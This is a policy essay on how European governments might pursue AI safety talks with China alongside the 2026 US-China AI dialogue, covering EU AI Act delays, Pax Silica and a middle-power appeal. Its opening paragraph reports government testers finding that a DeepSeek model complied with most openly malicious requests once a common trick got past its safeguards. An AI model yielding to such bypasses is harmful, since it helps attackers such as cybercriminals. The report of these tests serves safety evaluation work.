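How far a model lags in ability does not show how well its safeguards work. In September 2025 the American government's testing centre, CAISI, reported that a DeepSeek model complied with 94 per cent of openly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get past its safeguards, compared with 8 per cent for American models. Those models are now old, and CAISI belongs to the department that restricts chip sales to China, so the figures should be read with some caution. However, the British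 institute also found it easy to get past the cybersecurity safeguards on a DeepSeek model.

Weak safeguards would matter less if Chinese models were five years behind, because defenders would have had five years to prepare. With a gap of months, criminals could get nearly the best abilities for free while many European defenders were still waiting for access to the leading American models. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that keeping the American lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). That lead helps Europeans only as long as American companies and officials let them use the leading models.

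Europeans therefore have a practical reason to talk to Chinese developers before a release, when a developer can still filter its training data or wait a few months while others repair their software.

### Competition and the EU's delayed duties

The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, such as hiring software, were due to apply from 2 August 2026. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect six days earlier and postponed them to 2 December 2027. For AI built into certain products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as lifts and toys, it postponed the duties from August 2027 to August 2028.

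Fear of falling behind the United States and China was a major reason the European Commission proposed delaying the high-risk rules in the EU's AI Act. In July 2025, the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and the French AI developer Mistral, asked the Commission to pause parts of the Act for two years. In September, Mario Draghi, a former Italian prime minister who had written a report for the EU on its competitiveness, called for a pause in the high-risk rules. The Commission proposed the delay two months later.

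The delay also had an administrative reason. European standards bodies were late with the technical standards that set out how companies can comply, and companies could hardly prepare without them. This explains why the EU needed some delay, but competition probably explains why governments were so willing to grant 16 months.

The EU did not postpone the duties on the most capable general-purpose models or the start of their enforcement. Competition has thus done more to delay the EU's rules on everyday uses of AI than to weaken its rules on frontier risks, the subject it has most to discuss with China. But if a Commission official urges China to make its frontier guidance binding, the Chinese side can point out that the EU postponed some of its own binding rules.

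### From Geneva to the incident channel

American and Chinese officials held their first government talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* recounts that the American side, led by the National Security Council and the State Department, raised the misuse of AI, including by China. The Chinese side, led by the Foreign Ministry's department for North America, objected to American limits on chip exports. The two governments published separate readouts and did not agree on any joint project. That November, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed in Lima that humans must keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons.

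After Trump returned to office in 2025, American and Chinese negotiations on AI were mostly about chips until he visited Beijing in May 2026. On 19 May a Chinese spokesman announced that the two presidents had agreed to start a dialogue between their governments on AI. Trump sounded less sure, telling Fox News that he wanted some guardrails but that it was hard to agree on them "when we are competing with each other". Bessent told CNBC that the two sides would work on best practices to keep the models away from non-state actors, and that America's lead was one reason the talks could happen.

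Bessent and the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng prepared the next step in September, in talks that also covered trade (CNA's *US Treasury chief says meeting with China on trade, AI 'very successful'* (2026)). China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) describes the AI exchanges as part of consultations on the economy and trade. AI has therefore moved from diplomats and security officials to officials who also negotiate over tariffs and soybeans. These officials can offer each other more, but a trade dispute could also delay talks on safety. Such a dispute most likely held up the EU's digital meeting in June.

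Trump and Xi met in Washington later that week. They agreed on a channel for AI incidents and on what the White House calls the "Super Intelligence Dialogue". The White House said the leaders also agreed to use the term "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" (CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026)).

### Whether the dialogue met in November

The White House said that the new dialogue would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, wrote that the "next exchange" was due by then, which suggests that the September talks counted as the first. Bessent had already told an interviewer that senior officials would meet again in Shenzhen about two months later to discuss AI risks, according to the Hong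 Kong broadcaster Phoenix Television.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November and discussed AI. Xi called for closer coordination against safety risks and for AI to always remain under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Bessent said afterwards that the presidents had agreed that AI should not carry out major military actions on its own. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) claims a broader agreement on guardrails for AI safety, but the accounts of the meeting do not list them.

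VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that the military understanding does not appear in any written statement from the talks. It may be sincere, but nobody can hold either army to a statement made only in a television interview. "Major" is also vague. It would surely cover a strike on a city, but might not cover an automated defence system sinking a patrol boat.

None of these accounts mentions officials meeting separately under the new dialogue. Bessent travelled with Trump, so he may have discussed AI with He on the sidelines. By late November 2026 the leaders had talked, but no one had publicly confirmed that officials had met under the dialogue. The two presidents expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

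The incident channel also seems unfinished. In a speech reported on 11 November, Bessent said that the two countries were establishing a direct line for prompt warnings about serious incidents (Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026)). He also expected them to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. That exchange would cover the subject European testers most want to hear about from Chinese developers.

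### How Europeans reacted

European leaders said very little about the Washington summit. None applauded it, and the Commission made no comment, according to The Business Times' *No seat, no cards at the table*. The article reports that European governments used to fear a confrontation between the United States and China, and now also worry that the two will make deals at other countries' expense.

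Alicia García-Herrero, an economist at the Brussels think tank Bruegel, called Europe "non-existent" as a partner in talks about AI. She argues in *The seemingly irrelevant Xi-Trump summit points to an increasingly relevant N-2 problem* (García Herrero, 2026) that neither the United States nor China intends to slow down and that the rest of the world is not part of the conversation. She is right about the talks between the two countries, but her verdict is too broad for AI safety as a whole, because Europeans sit on the UN scientific panel with Chinese colleagues and Britain has had its own official dialogue with China.

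According to the Armenian news site Mitk, Virkkunen told a conference in Brussels a few days after the summit that the United States had said publicly that it did not want international regulation. She said the EU would still seek agreements on AI safety and security, and called for closer cooperation between national AI safety bodies. Her quoted remarks do not mention the new incident channel or any plan to ask China for a similar one.

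### Aligning with Washington

Britain has gone furthest in aligning with Washington on AI supply chains. On 15 November it was the only European country among the ten that signed the San Francisco Declaration, from the American-led group Pax Silica. In the text, printed in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026), the signatories call economic security fundamental to national security and the protection of sensitive technologies a shared endeavour. They plan five working groups, including one on the security and resilience of super intelligence.

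The argument for aligning with the United States is that the best models and chips are American and will remain so for some years, and that Washington will give trusted allies better access to them. The British institute was able to test Mythos when few others could, which gives this argument some support. But the June order cut off users in Europe even though the EU considered itself a trusted partner, so an ally can still lose access when an American official sees a security risk.

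European governments that align with the United States also assume that it will keep treating China mainly as a threat. Four days after the San Francisco signing, Trump discussed AI with Xi in Shenzhen. A European government that had refused safety talks with China out of loyalty would then have been stricter toward China than the United States was.

The EU, Germany and the Netherlands belong to Pax Silica, but no EU country signed the new declaration. EU governments had objected to vague definitions, the American wording about superintelligence and the risk to their freedom to regulate, according to Euronews' *Trump's upgrade of US-led AI alliance runs into European resistance* (2026). The declaration includes "knowledge" among the sensitive technologies to be protected, so a strict working group could object to a British tester sharing even a harmless method with a Chinese laboratory. The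 declaration does not forbid talks with China, however.

Chinese state media have treated the signing as hostile. Science and Technology Daily's *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026) accuses the signatories of building "an exclusive small circle" and blockading the AI supply chain. British diplomats can expect to hear that complaint if their AI dialogue has a second round.

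### Mediating between the two

Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, hopes to bring the United States and China into the same arrangement. Before the Washington summit, he said that guardrails would be in both countries' interest and that humans must stay in charge (DCNews' *22 de state susțin apelul pentru menținerea inteligenței artificiale „sub control uman”*, relaying Politico). France's president, Emmanuel Macron, stood beside Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, when Carney made a similar appeal, urging the United States, China, France and Canada to "join forces" on regulation, according to Yeni Şafak's *Carney urges major AI powers to ensure 'safe, effective' tech*.

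European mediation would depend on the United States and China sharing an interest, finding it hard to act on that interest alone, and accepting a European mediator. Their agreement to an incident channel suggests that they share an interest, but they reached it without European help, which weakens the case for a mediator. The EU is not an obvious choice because it has trade disputes with both countries, and neither are Finland and Norway, which belong to NATO.

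Europeans can still mediate more modestly by hosting meetings. After the Miami summit, Britain takes over the presidency of the G20, which includes both the United States and China, and Switzerland will host the next AI summit. Jonas Gahr Støre, Norway's prime minister, said he would be glad to see the British presidency take up the control of frontier AI. Britain could put incident reporting on the G20 agenda, so that the two rivals could discuss it without either having to ask for a meeting. Britain's signature in San Francisco may make Chinese officials warier of a British proposal, but they would still have to attend the G20 meetings.

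### Building European capacity first

Many Europeans think that the EU needs its own models, chips and computing power before anyone will listen to it. Laurent argues that the EU will have no influence without its own advances in AI. He thinks that if the United States and China ever agree on how fast to develop the most advanced models, Europe may merely apply the rules they set.

EU leaders held their first in-depth discussion of AI in Dublin on 13 November, where they heard from Arthur Mensch, who heads Mistral, and the scientist Geoffrey Hinton (Euronews' *EU leaders debate benefits and dangers of AI at Dublin summit* (2026)). Commission President Ursula von der Leyen said that technological sovereignty needed at least €500 billion of investment, according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes €500b tech sovereignty plan as AI faces 2027 reckoning*. The EU is mobilising around €30 billion,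 or 6 per cent of that sum, for seven large computing centres it calls AI gigafactories, although the €500 billion covers more than these centres. The leaders will discuss AI again in February 2027.

The June order strongly supports the premise that dependence is dangerous. The second premise, that Europe should build first and negotiate later, is harder to defend. The centres will take years to build and use, while Chinese developers have typically caught up with American ones in months. A new generation of open-weight models would therefore reach Europe before it has the computing power that is supposed to give it influence.

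Testing AI models costs much less than building them. Britain has no frontier developer to match the leading American ones, but its AI Security Institute can tell ministers what foreign models do. EU governments could give the AI Office and their own laboratories more testers now, which would also give them something to exchange with Chinese institutes. They can build this capacity while talking to China, as long as they do not treat it as a reason to delay those talks.

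### A coalition of middle powers

On 21 September, three days before the Washington summit, Stubb and Støre launched a joint appeal at the United Nations. In the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), the first 22 signatories make three requests:

- Companies should accept mandatory tests before release and give independent evaluators enough access.
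- Governments should coordinate standards and share reports of serious safety incidents.
- UN members should explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when a model crosses certain capability thresholds.

The signatories come from 20 countries and the European Commission. They include von der Leyen, Carney, Germany's chancellor Friedrich Merz, and the leaders of Kenya, Singapore and South Africa. The appeal is not binding and does not specify the thresholds. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) points out that the United States, China, Britain and France were absent from the first list. Italy and Poland were also absent.

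| Government or body | Call for Control, September 2026 (first list) | San Francisco Declaration, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Finland and Norway | Launched it | Did not sign |
| European Commission, Germany, Netherlands, Spain | Signed | Did not sign |
| Britain | Did not sign | Signed |
| France, Italy, Poland | Did not sign | Did not sign |
| Australia, Singapore, United Arab Emirates | Signed | Signed |
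| United States | Did not sign | Signed |
| China | Did not sign | Did not sign |

Supporters of a coalition argue that no middle power can match the United States or China alone, but that together middle powers can keep some choice. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) makes this case, and *As Trump's America goes it alone on AI* (McElroy, 2026) also argues that middle powers must find a workaround. The case for a coalition also depends on its members wanting the same things and on the two great powers caring what the members do.

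The EU's large market gives the coalition some weight, because companies want to sell there. Agreement among the members is less certain. Only eight of the EU's 27 member states were on the first list, and Laurent warns that such partnerships are inherently unstable. Australia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates signed both texts, so countries can evidently join a coalition without breaking with Washington, but some members might therefore side with Washington in a dispute.

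Von der Leyen and Carney also want a closer grouping. In Montreal in October, they presented an "Alliance for the Future" with Canada and the EU at its core. Arab News' *Carney, top EU official push Canada associate membership, wider alliance* describes its focus as critical minerals, supply chains, defence and security. The alliance could make its members less dependent on others, but it is not an AI safety body and does not include China.

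The Finnish and Norwegian appeal offers China more. It proposes an institution that builds on the UN, which Beijing prefers as the centre of AI governance, and the signatories say they do not want to widen the gap between countries in access to AI. In its 2025 action plan, China also called for sharing information about threats. The appeal is still open for endorsement, so Europeans could ask Beijing to sign it, or at least to say which part it objects to. Mandatory access for independent evaluators would probably be the hardest part for China to accept. The United States looks unlikely to support a UN body, and Stubb has said he would consider a body outside the UN to avoid losing countries solely over the link to the UN.

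Hardly any European leader holds just one of these positions. Von der Leyen signed the appeal, promotes the alliance with Canada and wants €500 billion for European technology, while the EU remains in Pax Silica. The positions compete mainly for attention and money. Safety talks with China are compatible with all four, but only mediation and the coalition provide a particular reason to start them.

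### What direct talks leave for Europe to do

Direct talks between Washington and Beijing reduce China's need for Europe. According to The Business Times, the truce between the two gives Beijing less incentive to offer Brussels anything. Antonio Barroso of Bloomberg Economics, quoted in Laurent's column, thinks it could free Xi to put more pressure on the EU. Both comments are about trade, but on AI too, Chinese officials may prefer to spend their limited time on the country with the most advanced models.

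The talks also give Europeans political cover against American objections. He Lifeng, who negotiates with Bessent, also leads the Chinese side in Britain's economic dialogue with China, so British officials could raise incident reporting at the next round, due in London, without waiting for a second AI dialogue.

A channel between Washington and Beijing would not automatically cover Europe's problems. Neither government has publicly promised to tell the Dutch government if an agent built on a Chinese open-weight model damages a hospital network in Rotterdam. The United States might pass on a warning, but it would decide what to include and when to send it. It also has less reason than European states to press China about the safeguards on its open models, because American companies make the strongest alternatives.

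A European channel is therefore less useful for bringing the two powers together than it was when Singer recommended one to Britain in 2024. It is still about as useful for warnings about incidents in Europe and for questions about the models Europeans download. It should also be easier to propose, since Beijing has now accepted the principle of an incident line with a rival. European governments could ask for a line on the same terms. They would do best to ask while the American talks are going well, because a new dispute over chips or tariffs could make China less willing to talk to anyone about AI. The American and Chinese presidents did still meet in Shenzhen on 19 November, although the US Commerce Department had restricted remote access to certain advanced chips three days earlier and China had objected.
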